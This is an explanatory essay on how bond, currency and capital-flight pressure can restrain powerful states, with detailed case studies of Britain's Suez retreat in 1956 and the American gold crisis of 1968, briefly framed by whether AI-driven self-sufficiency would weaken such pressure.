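# Financial market pressure on powerful states, and whether AI superiority would remove it

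## How markets can restrain a state

Governments depend on financial markets because they sell bonds to cover the gap between spending and taxes, their importers need foreign currency, and many of their taxpayers can move savings abroad. Investors can therefore make a policy expensive by selling the government's bonds or currency, demanding higher interest or moving capital out of the country. Economists call this pressure market discipline.

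Britain's withdrawal from Suez in 1956 is the usual example of a strong state giving way to financial pressure, and the turmoil in the market for American government bonds in 2025 renewed interest in the subject. In other cases the pressure failed or never came. It is unclear how much such pressure constrains the largest states, and whether it would still do so if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots let a state produce what it needs without foreign lenders, suppliers or workers. Such a state might have little reason to care what investors think.

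Market pressure reaches a government through the bond market, the currency and capital flight. In a bad crisis all three operate at once, but they work differently and do damage at different speeds.

### The bond market

A government bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Its first buyer can resell it at any price a second buyer will accept, and the government's payments stay the same. If a bond pays $4 a year for ever, someone who buys it for $100 earns 4% a year. If many holders sell at once and the price drops to $80, the next buyer earns 5%, because the bond still pays $4 a year. This return is called the bond yield, and it rises whenever the price falls.

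The sale costs the government nothing on the day, because the people who paid $100 bear the loss. The government pays when it next borrows, since nobody will lend to it at 4% while its old bonds yield 5%. Governments borrow all the time, mostly to repay earlier debt. According to the *Global Debt Report 2026*, the central governments of the OECD's 38 member countries, most of them rich, borrowed a record $17 trillion in 2025. About $13.5 trillion of this, close to 80%, was refinancing, which replaces old debt as it falls due. Even a government that balanced its budget tomorrow would have to keep borrowing for years to repay old debt.

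How quickly higher yields raise a government's interest bill depends on how soon its existing debt falls due. The average maturity is 8 years across OECD countries, but 4.25 in Türkiye and 13.5 in Britain, so a British finance minister has far more time than a Turkish one to wait for yields to fall. Many governments have recently shifted towards shorter-term debt because long bonds have become costly to issue. In 2025 OECD governments sold only 6% as much debt of 30 years or more as debt of one to five years, the lowest ratio since at least 2008. This saves interest now, but the next rise in yields will affect their interest bills sooner.

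Yields can rise even when investors don't object to a policy. When Germany announced a large defence and infrastructure package in March 2025, its ten-year yield rose by more than half a percentage point within the month. Investors expected Germany to issue many more bonds, and a larger supply lowers bond prices, which raises yields, whatever investors think of the spending. Lenders rarely refuse a large, rich state outright. Some observers took a run of poorly attended bond auctions as a sign that the market was near its limit. The OECD doubts this, arguing that widely traded government bonds still find buyers once the price has fallen far enough. For such states, market pressure takes the form of higher borrowing costs, which a government may decide to pay.

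The pressure markets can exert also depends on who holds the debt. In many countries the central bank is still the largest domestic holder of government debt, and central banks do not usually sell in a panic. But many major central banks are reducing their holdings. The OECD warns that the investors who now matter more respond faster to price and more often trade with borrowed money, which leaves markets more vulnerable to shocks.

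### What a higher yield costs

The cost to the state follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. This year's debt equals last year's debt, plus the interest on it, minus the primary surplus, which is what the government collects beyond its spending on everything except interest. Divide all of this by gross domestic product (GDP), which has meanwhile grown, and the result is the equation that the economist Olivier Blanchard (2021), in *Thoughts about fiscal policy*, takes as his starting point:

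d = (1 + r)/(1 + g) × d₋₁ − s

Here d is the ratio of debt to GDP, d₋₁ the same ratio a year earlier, r the interest rate, g the growth rate of the economy and s the primary surplus as a share of GDP. Either both r and g must be net of inflation, or neither should be. To keep the ratio steady, the government needs a primary surplus of (r − g)/(1 + g) times the debt ratio.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, and the interest rate and GDP growth are both 3%. The government can then hold the debt ratio steady without a primary surplus. If investors demand 4% instead, the government will pay an extra 1% of GDP in interest each year once it has refinanced all its debt. To hold the ratio steady, it must then raise taxes or cut spending by almost as much (0.97% of GDP, because GDP has grown slightly since it took on the debt). If it does neither, the ratio rises to about 101% after a year and 110% after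 ten. Interest payments across the OECD area were 3.3% of GDP in 2025, so an extra 1% of GDP would raise them by nearly a third. But the cost rises gradually, as the government refinances its debt. If a quarter of the debt falls due in the first year, the extra cost that year is at most 0.25% of GDP.

A government can live with that for quite a while. The greater danger is that interest rates and default risk push each other up. Suppose lenders see a 5% chance that the state will default next year, and expect to lose half their money if it does. Their expected loss is 2.5%, so to earn 3% on average they must charge about 5.6%. The higher rate makes the debt grow faster, which makes default more likely, which raises the rate again. Blanchard concludes that the probability of default typically shifts from low to high very suddenly. He also finds that calm and panicked outcomes are both possible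 over a very wide range of debt levels, starting from quite low ones.

This is roughly what happened to the weaker members of the euro area in 2011 and 2012. Money and Banking's *Fiscal Sustainability* describes how their interest rates surged while their economies slowed or shrank, so r rose as g fell. The same primer notes that Japan has had the highest debt ratio of any advanced economy since 1980 and also the lowest risk premium, the extra interest lenders ask for the chance of default. The size of a debt is therefore a poor guide to whether investors will lose confidence in the borrower.

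The equation also shows when the bond market hardly constrains a government. If growth exceeds the interest rate, the debt ratio shrinks by itself, and the government can run a primary deficit year after year without raising the ratio. CORE Econ's textbook *Public debt* gives two examples, both with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 1%. With interest at 3% and growth at 4%, the ratio stays constant. With interest at 4% and growth at 3%, it rises by two percentage points a year.

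*Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (Blanchard, 2019) found that safe interest rates in the United States have usually been below the growth rate, which makes debt easier to sustain. Blanchard does not treat this as permanent. In later notes, he advises asking how far interest rates might plausibly rise relative to growth, and whether the government could then run the surplus it would need. In his example, debt is 100% of GDP, the primary deficit is 1% of GDP, and the interest rate might exceed the growth rate by two percentage points within five years. Stabilizing the debt would then require a primary surplus of 2%, a swing of three points of GDP. Investors have to guess whether a parliament would vote for that.

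### The currency and capital flight

Foreigners who sell a country's bonds usually want to exchange the proceeds for another currency, so trouble in the bond market tends to spread to the exchange rate. The consequences depend on whether the government has promised to hold that rate.

If a state has not promised to hold its exchange rate, its currency falls when investors sell it. Imports cost more, prices rise, and the central bank may raise interest rates to stop the inflation from spreading. Voters and firms bear the cost, often within months. But there is no fixed rate to collapse suddenly, and a cheaper currency helps exporters.

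A government that has pegged its currency to gold or to another currency faces a harder problem, because its central bank must buy the currency from everyone who wants to sell at the official price. It pays with its foreign reserves, the gold and foreign money it keeps to pay for imports and support the currency. If it holds $20 billion and loses $2 billion a week, the reserves will last ten weeks, and in practice fewer, because traders can do the same calculation. They gain a lot if they sell before a devaluation and lose little if the devaluation never happens, so the selling speeds up as the reserves run down. The government can devalue, which breaks a public promise and immediately makes imports more expensive. It can raise interest rates until holding the currency is profitable again, which causes a slump at home. It can restrict the movement of money. Or it can borrow reserves from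 another state or from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign money, but it then depends on whoever decides on the loan.

Capital flight is a rapid movement of money out of a country by residents or foreigners who fear losses there. It overlaps with the currency channel, since money that leaves has to pass through the foreign exchange market, but it also does damage through the banking system. When depositors empty their accounts, banks have less to lend, and firms that can no longer borrow postpone investment or close. The people moving money out are often the country's own citizens, who may own no government bonds. A government can respond with capital controls, which are legal limits on taking money abroad. These work for a time, but they also confirm the fears of people whose money is still in the country and discourage others from bringing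 money in.

### Which states are exposed

Some governments can easily withstand a loss of confidence that would ruin others. A currency peg makes a government more vulnerable, for the reasons just given, and low foreign currency reserves make the problem worse. Dependence on imports leaves even less time to respond, because a state that buys its fuel or food abroad cannot simply stop paying for them when its foreign currency runs low.

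The make-up of the debt matters as much as its size. A government with short-term debt has to return to its lenders soon and often. The OECD calculates that 52% of low-income countries' outstanding government bonds fall due by 2028. Debt in a foreign currency is even more dangerous, because the government cannot create the money it owes. In *Anthology of Bishop on Market Discipline in EMU*, the financial analyst Graham Bishop (2023) recalls making the same argument about the euro before it existed. He argued that a government's debt is of a fundamentally different quality once it owes money that it cannot order anyone to print. A state that borrows in its own currency can always pay, though perhaps in money that has lost value. But lenders who expect inflation charge a higher interest rate to cover it, so, as CORE Econ shows, only unexpected inflation shrinks the debt ratio, unless the government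 can compel people to lend.

Many governments have had the power to set the terms of their own borrowing. The Bank of England's *Developing voluntary domestic markets for government debt* describes an arrangement in which the finance minister announces the interest rates, banks and other institutions must hold government debt regardless of the return, and the central bank covers any shortfall. Such a government borrows cheaply, and bondholders cannot make it pay a higher rate until they are free to refuse to lend.

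To restrain a state, lenders also need more than the freedom to refuse. Lane (1993), in *Market Discipline*, an IMF staff paper, lists four conditions for markets to stop a government from borrowing beyond its means: capital markets must be open, lenders must be able to find out what the borrower already owes, nobody can expect a bailout, and the borrower must respond to market signals. The fourth is the difficult one for powerful states, since a government may see its yields rise, understand why, and carry on borrowing.

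### Discipline and coercion

Market pressure comes from investors protecting their own money. Governments also put financial pressure on each other deliberately, by blocking a loan or freezing another country's reserves, which is called financial coercion. The two can look identical to the affected country's finance ministry, because in both cases reserves fall and the currency weakens.

Market discipline, unlike coercion by another state, needs no plan or common purpose. *Fiscal rules and market discipline* (Ilzetzki and Thysen, 2024) models lenders who cannot tell how prone a government is to borrow too much and default, and who charge it more as its debt becomes excessive. None of them is trying to change the government's foreign policy, whereas a coercing state usually is. That state can call off the pressure when its demand is met, but a government has nobody to negotiate with when thousands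 of fund managers are selling.

Market pressure and coercion by other governments often occur together. A rival government can exploit a run on a currency, and its threats may start one. Sometimes it can coerce a state just by refusing to help while private investors sell. Observers can then easily credit markets with a result that a foreign treasury brought about.

### Grant and Keohane's claim about powerful states

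The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane placed market pressure within a wider theory of how to check power across borders. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must broadly accept the standards and the right to judge, so coercion does not count as accountability, however good the cause. An earlier draft of the paper (Grant and Keohane 2004) gives NATO's 1999 war against Serbia as an example of such coercion, because the war punished by force, even though it may have answered real abuses of power.

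Grant and Keohane's published article lists seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, including courts, funding bodies, reputation and markets. In market accountability, shareholders, bondholders and consumers hold firms and governments to account, and the penalty is more expensive capital or none at all. Grant and Keohane stress that firms and governments are accountable to these people, not to an abstract force called "the market". Their example is investors refusing to finance the governments of developing countries during world financial crises. An earlier article, Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), describes how this works using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. Investors mostly leave, and seldom ask a government to explain itself.

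Grant and Keohane think some governments do not answer to investors at all. Poor states that rely on foreign aid face real supervision from their funders, and middling democracies need the cooperation of their neighbours. Autocracies that finance themselves and need little from the rest of the world, such as North Korea, are very hard to hold accountable. They write that large and powerful states "do not depend on subventions [grants of money] from others or on markets". Only reputation and the opinion of their peers check such states from outside with any consistency. The United States was, in Grant and Keohane's view, largely immune from sanctions when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

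The paper makes its point about markets in half a sentence and offers no financial evidence for it. Taken literally, the claim that a powerful state does not depend on markets is hard to accept. The United States accounted for about 70% of all OECD refinancing in 2025, or more than $9 trillion, and a government that must sell that many bonds needs buyers. A more charitable reading is that the world wants dollars so badly that Washington can always borrow, whatever it does, so its dependence on investors never restrains it. This is a claim about history, and a single case of a powerful state changing course because investors pulled out would count against it.

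Whether a case shows markets restraining a state depends partly on whether there was pressure and who applied it. Yields, exchange rates and reserve losses usually show whether there was pressure, though a yield can rise for reasons unrelated to the disputed policy. If another government applied most of the pressure, the case is evidence of financial coercion and only weak evidence about investors.

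The hardest question to answer is whether policy would have changed without market pressure, because governments under financial strain are often losing a war or an election as well, and ministers who want to retreat may use the markets as an excuse. The timing of decisions and records of what officials feared when they made them help to answer it. Market influence can also be underestimated. Grant and Keohane note that the mere prospect of a sanction can deter, and a government that drops a plan for fear of the bond market leaves no crisis to study.

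## Britain at Suez, 1956

Britain retreated twice in the Suez crisis. On 6 November 1956, less than a week after British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt, the Cabinet agreed to a ceasefire. On 3 December the government announced that it would withdraw all its troops from Egypt. The pound was in much deeper trouble in December than in early November, and by then ministers had also learned what the United States wanted in return for help. The familiar account, in which investors sold the pound, Britain ran short of dollars and the government had to give in, treats the two retreats as one.

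### Why the pound was vulnerable

Britain had promised to keep the pound at $2.80, the rate it had set in 1949 under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, but the price could move between $2.78 and $2.82. When it neared the bottom of that range, the Bank of England used dollars from the official reserves to buy pounds. *The Bank on the Market* (Naef 2022) reconstructs this routine from the dealers' daily reports. The Bank kept its purchases secret and liked to surprise the market, but it could not hide the fall in reserves for long because the government published the total every month.

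The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve. Falling below that level would not trigger anything automatically, but the Bank assumed that dealers would take it as a sign that Britain might devalue the pound or let it float (Boughton 2001, *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century*). Boughton, a former official historian of the IMF, gives several reasons why the government dreaded either step. Ministers thought the exchange rate of $2.80 suited British trade. With the canal closed, Britain would have to pay for oil in dollars, and ministers feared that a cheaper pound would then cause inflation. Other countries also held pounds as reserves, and a devaluation would have cut the value of those reserves.

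Britain faced a run on the pound even though it had a surplus throughout 1956 and 1957 on its current account, which covers trade in goods and services and income from foreign investments. Such a surplus does not protect a currency that foreigners already hold in large amounts, since they can sell their holdings regardless of that year's trade. Most of Britain's debts to foreign holders of pounds dated from the Second World War. *Zombie International Currency*, a history of the pound after 1945, notes that these debts were concentrated in the sterling area, a group of countries that kept their currencies fixed to the pound.

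Ordinary trade could drain the reserves too. A British importer who owes dollars in March can pay in December to be safe, and a foreigner who owes pounds can wait in the hope that they will be cheaper by spring. The Bank of England's *Leads and lags in overseas trade* (1961) describes how such changes in timing can affect the reserves markedly with no change in the underlying trade balance. If a country imports $1 billion of goods a month, all paid for in foreign currency, and its importers begin paying a week early, the reserves lose about $230 million. The Spectator (1956) attributed a great part of Britain's losses that autumn to foreign traders and bankers who were trying to hold no more pounds than they needed, and only some to outright speculation.

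Traders doubted the pound well before the fighting began. Klug and Smith (1999), in *Suez and Sterling, 1956*, studied daily data on Britain's reserves and the pound's exchange rate, including forward rates, which are prices agreed today for currency to be delivered later. They cite the economist Lars Svensson, who proposed using forward rates as a simple test of whether traders believe a government's promise to support its currency. The Bank of England had promised to support the pound at $2.78, so nobody who trusted that promise would sell pounds for delivery in three months at $2.77. Klug and Smith find that support at the lower limit had lost credibility as early as July. Egypt nationalized the canal on 26 July, so confidence was either weak before the crisis or fell within days of its start, about three months before the invasion.

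Klug and Smith also estimated what made the Bank step in, using a reaction function, which relates its daily purchases and sales of currency to movements in exchange rates. The Bank responded strongly to the official rate and also to the New York price of "transferable" sterling, pounds that some foreigners could spend among themselves but could not officially exchange for dollars. Naef made a similar estimate for 1953 to 1958 and found both effects, with the response to the official rate about six times as strong, but no measurable response to the forward rate. Klug and Smith infer that the Bank's central aim was to make the pound freely convertible, which a devaluation would have set back.

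### From the nationalization to the ceasefire

After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, took over the canal company, Britain first tried financial coercion of its own by blocking Egypt's holdings of pounds, to little effect. On 29 August, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Eden, describing how China had got round the block (*Suez and the economy*, Macmillan, 1956). China owed Egypt money, so it bought Swiss francs and paid in those.

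Macmillan's main worry in the letter was the pound. He had planned to tell the press how much the canal and its oil mattered to Britain, but had decided to say as little as possible, because alarmed foreigners could easily withdraw their sterling. He expected the reserves to show a loss of more than $100 million for August. Fear of the market had already changed what ministers said in public, but their military planning continued.

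Macmillan was counting on American help. In late September he sounded out the US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, in Washington and came home confident, although Humphrey had promised him nothing. He arranged no loan in October, when, by Boughton's account, the reserves were falling only slowly. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October under a joint plan with Britain and France. The next day, according to The Spectator (1996), Macmillan warned the Cabinet that Britain might need American money and should not alienate Washington more than it had to. Britain and France began their offensive on 31 October. The government had gone to war despite the falling reserves and the likely need for a loan.

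The attack made the losses much worse. On 2 November the United Nations General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of forces. Britain and France ignored it and assaulted the Canal Zone on 5 November. The following morning the British Cabinet agreed to a ceasefire.

### The disputed £100 million

Most participants later credited Macmillan with swaying that meeting. According to his authorized biographer, Alistair Horne, he announced that Britain had lost £100 million ($280 million) in a week, an eighth of its remaining reserves. Macmillan reportedly added that sellers, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, were dumping pounds in New York, and that Washington would block any IMF loan until Britain accepted the ceasefire.

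The historian Diane Kunz (1990) checked these claims against British and American records and concluded that only the warning about the IMF was accurate. She found that Macmillan learned on 7 November that the loss for the first week of the month was $85 million, or about £30 million. The month's losses did not reach $200 million until 16 November. The records first show heavy sales of pounds in New York on 20 and 21 November, two weeks after the Cabinet met.

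The table shows the actual losses alongside the main events. The June figure comes from Macmillan's answer in Parliament, printed in Hansard (1956), the official record of debates. The later month-end figures follow from his statement of 4 December, also in Hansard, and the figures for 7 and 16 November follow from the losses Kunz reports.

| Date in 1956 | Reserves ($ million) | Stage of the crisis |
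|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 2,385 | Egypt has not yet nationalized the canal |
| 30 September | 2,328 | Britain and France are preparing for war |
| 31 October | 2,244 | The British and French offensive begins |
| 7 November | about 2,159 | The Cabinet accepted a ceasefire the day before |
| 16 November | about 2,044 | British troops remain in Egypt |
| 30 November | 1,965 | Britain announces its withdrawal three days later |

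When ministers agreed to the ceasefire, the reserves were almost $160 million above the $2 billion floor. If Britain had really lost $280 million, as Macmillan said, they would have been slightly below it. Anyone who believed his figure had reason to think Britain was already in the emergency it actually reached in late November.

The true loss was still alarming. Britain had lost $84 million in all of October, so the rate of loss had more than quadrupled. With the correct number, the chancellor could still have made a respectable, though less frightening, case to his colleagues for stopping.

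Kunz thinks Macmillan knew his figure was false. She rules out the possibility that he had confused pounds with dollars, because he was shrewd, understood finance and would have checked his numbers on a question of national security. She argues that he could also expect to go unchallenged, because the only colleagues able to dispute the figure were Eden and R. A. Butler, a former chancellor. Eden was ill, and Butler had never liked the military plan.

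This argument relies on his character and opportunity, and other historians deny that he lied. The figure comes from later biographies, which differ slightly. Anthony Howard's life of Butler, for example, gives $270 million. The figure is also suspiciously close to the $279 million that Britain lost in the whole of November, a total nobody could have known on the 6th. People recalling the meeting years later may have attached the published monthly total to it.

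Kunz's finding about American selling is more secure. The US government's sterling holdings fell from £30 million at the end of September to £26 million at the end of December. Washington could have sold more between those dates and bought it back, but the entire holding was worth only about $84 million, roughly what Britain lost in the first week of November. The United States therefore could not have mounted much of an attack by selling pounds, and could do far more harm by refusing to lend dollars.

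### From the ceasefire to the withdrawal

Macmillan expected the ceasefire to satisfy the United States even with British and French troops still in Egypt. But the United States wanted Britain to comply with the whole UN resolution, including the withdrawal of forces, and would not support the pound until it did.

The selling of pounds continued after the ceasefire, and about 70% of November's reserve losses came after the first week. Losses averaged about $12 million a day in the first seven days and $13 million in the next nine. They then fell to under $6 million a day for the rest of the month, though Britain had added some $30 million to its reserves by selling American government securities, which may have hidden part of the loss. Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Position* (1956) shows that not all of November's fall was flight from the pound. Britain paid $28 million to the European Payments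 Union, through which European countries settled their trade accounts, for debts it had run up in October. Even so, Naef's data show that the Bank sold more dollars in November 1956 than in any other month between 1952 and 1958.

Traders kept selling sterling after the fighting stopped because they feared a devaluation more than the war, and the ceasefire had brought Britain no dollars. Each week without American support made a devaluation more likely.

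Macmillan tried unsuccessfully to meet Humphrey in late November. On the 22nd he sent Humphrey the telegram published as *Suez and the United States* (Macmillan, 1956). He blamed the losses on politics, which had hurt Britain's position as "the major banker for the world", and warned that an economic disaster would be a victory for the communists. He also mentioned that American officials received Britain's reserve figures every week. They could therefore watch the reserves approach the $2 billion floor before the monthly public announcement.

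Humphrey replied that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Even then, he doubted that Britain could have more than $561 million from the IMF, the most it could draw without a stand-by arrangement (a promise of further credit if the borrower needs it). He argued that a larger sum might start a run on the IMF.

Britain had little time. On 4 December Macmillan would have to publish the November figures, revealing that the reserves had fallen below the floor. Britain also owed the European Payments Union about $50 million in gold or dollars in December, and the United States and Canada about $180 million on postwar loans at the end of the month. Without help or relief, these payments alone would have reduced the reserves to about $1.73 billion.

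Humphrey was on holiday until 3 December, so any agreement had to come that day. The Cabinet accepted the UN's demand for withdrawal and set a deadline of 22 December for the last troops to leave. British representatives then met Humphrey to find out what Britain would get in return. Boughton recounts that Humphrey first repeated his objections to a large IMF loan, then astonished his visitors by dropping them and proposing that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange a stand-by for another $739 million. The total of $1.3 billion equalled Britain's full IMF quota and about two-thirds of its remaining reserves. One British participant said Humphrey wanted to show the world that the pound could withstand any attack.

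The loan did not fit the IMF's rules, which barred it from financing a "large and sustained" outflow of capital. Britain could have managed a smaller or briefer outflow without the IMF. IMF staff nevertheless stated openly in their report that the money was for capital outflows, and warned of damage to the international financial system if the IMF refused. For weeks the obstacle had been American consent. A week after Humphrey gave it, the Executive Board approved the request on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining.

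Macmillan could now publish the bad figures together with good news. Hansard records that he told the Commons on 4 December that Britain was approaching the IMF. He said the government also owned $750 million to $1 billion of dollar securities, and an American agency would lend against them if asked. The US Treasury would recommend that Congress waive about $82 million of interest. At home, Macmillan added a shilling a gallon to petrol duty and threatened to raise income tax. Harold Wilson, speaking for the opposition, complained that he should have gone to the IMF three weeks earlier, before so much speculation. At that time, Washington had been blocking Britain's access to the IMF. The Spectator reported that some inquiries for sterling came from New York immediately after the statement.

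### Other reasons to stop

The government was under pressure from several directions on 6 November. The UN vote had isolated Britain diplomatically, but it does not by itself explain the decision to cease fire, since British troops landed three days after it. The vote did set the terms that the United States later insisted on. The Soviet threats fit the timing of the ceasefire better, since they were made on 5 and 6 November. In his memoirs, Eden called the run on the pound a worse danger than those threats. His account is some evidence, though he may have preferred blaming the currency market to admitting that the Soviet Union had frightened him.

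Commonwealth opposition weakened Britain's claim to be acting for anyone but itself. The history site Weapons and Warfare names Canada, India and Pakistan among the hostile governments and says that President Eisenhower exploited this. Sterling-area governments could have sold pounds in protest, but neither Boughton nor Kunz attributes the run on the pound to them. Eden's own weakness probably mattered more. He was ill, facing a disaster he had caused, and unwilling to fight his most capable colleague over money.

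The oil shortage mattered mainly to the December decision to withdraw, because it grew worse the longer the canal stayed shut. The Iraq Petroleum Company's pipelines were also out of use. Time's December report *Worse to Come* forecast that Britain would have no more than three-quarters of its normal supply. Buying replacement oil with dollars would drain the reserves further, so the shortage also worsened the currency crisis. Relief again depended partly on the United States, which was in no hurry to provide it. The US State Department's official record, *Suez Crisis*, covers Europe's oil supply and the decision to withdraw in one chapter, and the Soviet threat and the ceasefire in another.

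France and Israel also withdrew, although Boughton points out that neither had a convertible currency and that speculation against them was unimportant. Diplomatic pressure could evidently work without a run on the currency. But France was fighting a joint campaign with Britain and could hardly continue once Britain had stopped, so the run on the pound may have indirectly forced French troops out too. Israel's case also differed from Britain's, because it had its own reasons for fighting and its own dealings with Washington.

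The IMF also lent France, Israel and Egypt a total of about $300 million over nine months, which Boughton describes as conventional support for their balance of payments. Britain's importance as a financial centre made it more vulnerable, and it needed far more because it was trying to defend sterling. Macmillan estimated that half the world's trade used the currency, and foreigners could sell it through gaps in Britain's capital controls.

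### Market discipline or American coercion?

Britain decided to withdraw mainly because of American coercion. Private sellers had created the emergency, but they wanted to get out of the pound before a devaluation, not to force Britain out of Egypt. A large American loan would probably have reassured them even with British troops still on the canal. Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, made withdrawal a condition of American support, so Britain could end the crisis by reaching a deal with one official. He withheld support until the Cabinet met the condition, then offered more than he had previously said was possible.

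Without the run, though, Humphrey's refusal would have had little effect. A country with a current account surplus and over $2 billion in reserves does not normally need an emergency loan. Investors created that need, and the United States set the terms for meeting it. The Cabinet gave in on the last day before it had to publish the November figures, which is strong evidence that this combination determined when Britain left.

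It is harder to say what decided the ceasefire. The market pressure was real but recent, and the reserves had not reached the floor. Ministers also faced pressure from the UN, Soviet threats and a correct warning that Washington would block an IMF loan. If Macmillan did claim a loss of £100 million, the Cabinet was reacting to a figure more than three times the actual loss. The market would still have influenced the decision, but largely through a chancellor who wanted a ceasefire and exaggerated the danger.

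At November's rate of loss, Britain's remaining reserves would have lasted another seven months, though runs tend to speed up. The government also had dollar securities it could sell or borrow against. It could have let the pound fall and kept its troops in Egypt, but ministers judged that the $2.80 exchange rate and the pound's international role mattered more than the canal. A government with no fixed rate to defend might have decided differently.

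Suez is therefore hard to reconcile with Grant and Keohane's claim that large and powerful states do not depend on markets or on money from others. Britain in 1956 had nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and the second-largest quota at the IMF, yet a loss of confidence in its currency helped to end its military campaign. But the case shows dependence on another government more clearly than dependence on investors. Peden (2012), in *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power*, argues that the crisis merely confirmed Britain's existing reliance on the United States and that the Treasury already knew the pound was weak. When the dollar came under strain in the following decade, the United States had no richer ally that could put the same pressure on it.

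## The United States, gold and the Vietnam War, 1965–1971

In March 1968 President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send another 206,000 soldiers to Vietnam while investors drained the American gold reserves. He sent only a small fraction of that number, and on 31 March he announced a halt to the bombing of most of North Vietnam. The sequence resembles Suez, except that in 1971 Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, removed the source of the pressure by refusing to pay out any more gold.

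### The promise of gold at $35 an ounce

Under the Bretton Woods system, other governments fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. This promise, called dollar-gold convertibility, covered only governments and central banks. Private investors bought gold in London, where heavy demand could push the price above $35 and suggest that the official price was too low. From 1961 the United States and seven European countries tried to prevent this by selling gold from their reserves in London, an arrangement called the London Gold Pool. Private buyers could therefore reduce American gold reserves even though the US Treasury would not deal with them.

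The economist Robert Triffin argued in 1959 that the promise to convert dollars into gold at $35 an ounce would become less credible the longer the system worked. As trade grew, central banks wanted larger reserves, but miners did not produce enough gold at that price to supply them. Central banks made up the difference with dollars, which they accumulated when the United States paid more money abroad than it took in. Ending these payments deficits would leave the world short of reserves, but if they continued, foreign claims would outgrow the gold behind them, and holders would have reason to convert their dollars while they still could. In a 1978 summary quoted in Exante Data's *The end of Bretton Woods after fifty years*, Triffin wrote that continued deficits would bring about a "gold and dollar crisis". Economists call this problem the Triffin dilemma.

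Some critics thought the United States could escape the dilemma by doubling the price of gold, which would double the dollar value of its gold stock. American officials refused, partly because large producers such as South Africa and the Soviet Union would gain most. A higher price would also have rewarded governments that had already exchanged their dollars for gold, at the expense of those that had kept them.

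At the end of 1957 the United States held nearly $23 billion of gold, far more than foreign governments could claim. By early 1965 the stock had fallen to $15.1 billion, a 26-year low, according to Time's *Money*. The IMF's *Money Matters* reports that by 1966 it was $13.2 billion, while foreign governments and central banks held over $14 billion in dollars. If they had all asked for gold at once, there would not have been enough. American law also still reserved part of the gold as backing for banknotes, so not all of it was available to them.

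This decline began before Johnson escalated the war. In an oral history published by the LBJ Library (2025), Frederick Deming, a senior Treasury official under Johnson, dated the chronic payments deficits to 1958. They averaged close to $4 billion a year until 1960 and about $2.5 billion over the next four years. In 1965 and 1966, as the war escalated, they were only about $1.25 billion. In 1967 the deficit jumped to $3.5 billion.

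President Charles de Gaulle of France publicly attacked the dollar's role in 1965, and Time reported that France had converted $150 million into gold. This was 1% of the American gold stock, but it drew other dollar holders' attention to the problem. The system gave France the right to buy the gold, but its purpose was partly political, which made the purchases closer to financial coercion than to market discipline.

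Most other governments held back from converting their dollars into gold, because a rush to convert would have reduced the value of the dollars they still had and because several of them relied on American troops. In 1967 the head of West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to convert the bank's dollars, while Washington was considering withdrawing soldiers from Germany. The United States could pressure its creditors in a way that Britain could not in 1956.

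### The run of March 1968

Britain devalued the pound in November 1967, and investors began to buy gold, betting that the dollar would be next. *Telegram From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson in Texas* lists the pool's losses that week as $28 million on Monday, $45 million on Tuesday and $104 million on Wednesday. The United States supplied 60% of this gold. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, blamed the jump on rumours fed by leaks from Paris that France had left the pool in June.

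The administration restricted American companies' investment abroad and tried to limit foreign travel. It also asked Congress to release the gold that backed the country's banknotes. Janeway (1968) reported in *LBJ and gold* that the House of Representatives agreed by only 199 votes to 190. *Time* quoted Roy Reierson, chief economist of Bankers Trust in New York, who wanted to close the gold pool and keep gold at $35 an ounce for settling debts between countries. The government did both within months.

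At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The historian Daniel Sargent, in *The Economics of the Vietnam War*, argues that uncertainty about whether Johnson would send more troops set off the dollar crisis that officials had long feared. Investors had reason to worry about how he would pay for them. Johnson had expanded the war from 1965 without raising taxes, because he feared for his social programmes and for his party in the 1966 elections. By Sargent's figures, war spending rose from just under 1% of GDP in 1965 to 3.6% in 1968. The economy was already booming, so the extra demand pushed up prices.

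The World Gold Council's *Memoranda on the Gold Pool, 1968* reprints three of Rostow's memos to Johnson from the worst days of the crisis. On 9 March Rostow passed on the views of a group of outside advisers, who considered a tax increase essential, opposed any rise in the gold price, and thought the government would have to close the pool and stop controlling the market price within 30 days. On 12 March he reported that the pool's members would commit $500 million, with another $500 million in reserve. He warned that this would last only days at the rate gold was leaving London. The loss on 14 March was $372 million, about 330 tonnes of gold at the official price, and Rostow feared that the next day's loss could reach $1 billion.

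That night Washington asked Britain to close the London gold market. The United States promised that governments could still buy and sell gold at $35, according to the World Gold Council's *Statement by Secretary Fowler and Chairman Martin of the Federal Reserve Board*. Over the weekend the central bank governors of the United States and six European countries, but not France, met in Washington and abolished the pool. They also reaffirmed their exchange rates and gave more support to the pound, according to the World Gold Council's *Washington Communique*. Governments now traded gold with each other at $35, while private buyers paid the market price. Investors could no longer drain official reserves by buying in London.

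The US Treasury recorded net gold sales of about $1.2 billion to Western Europe in the first three months of 1968, including $900 million to Britain. The Bank of England sold gold in London for the pool, so most of the British total probably ended up with private buyers. France was not among the recorded buyers. De Gaulle had encouraged doubts about the dollar, but the run came mainly from investors protecting their money or hoping for a profit.

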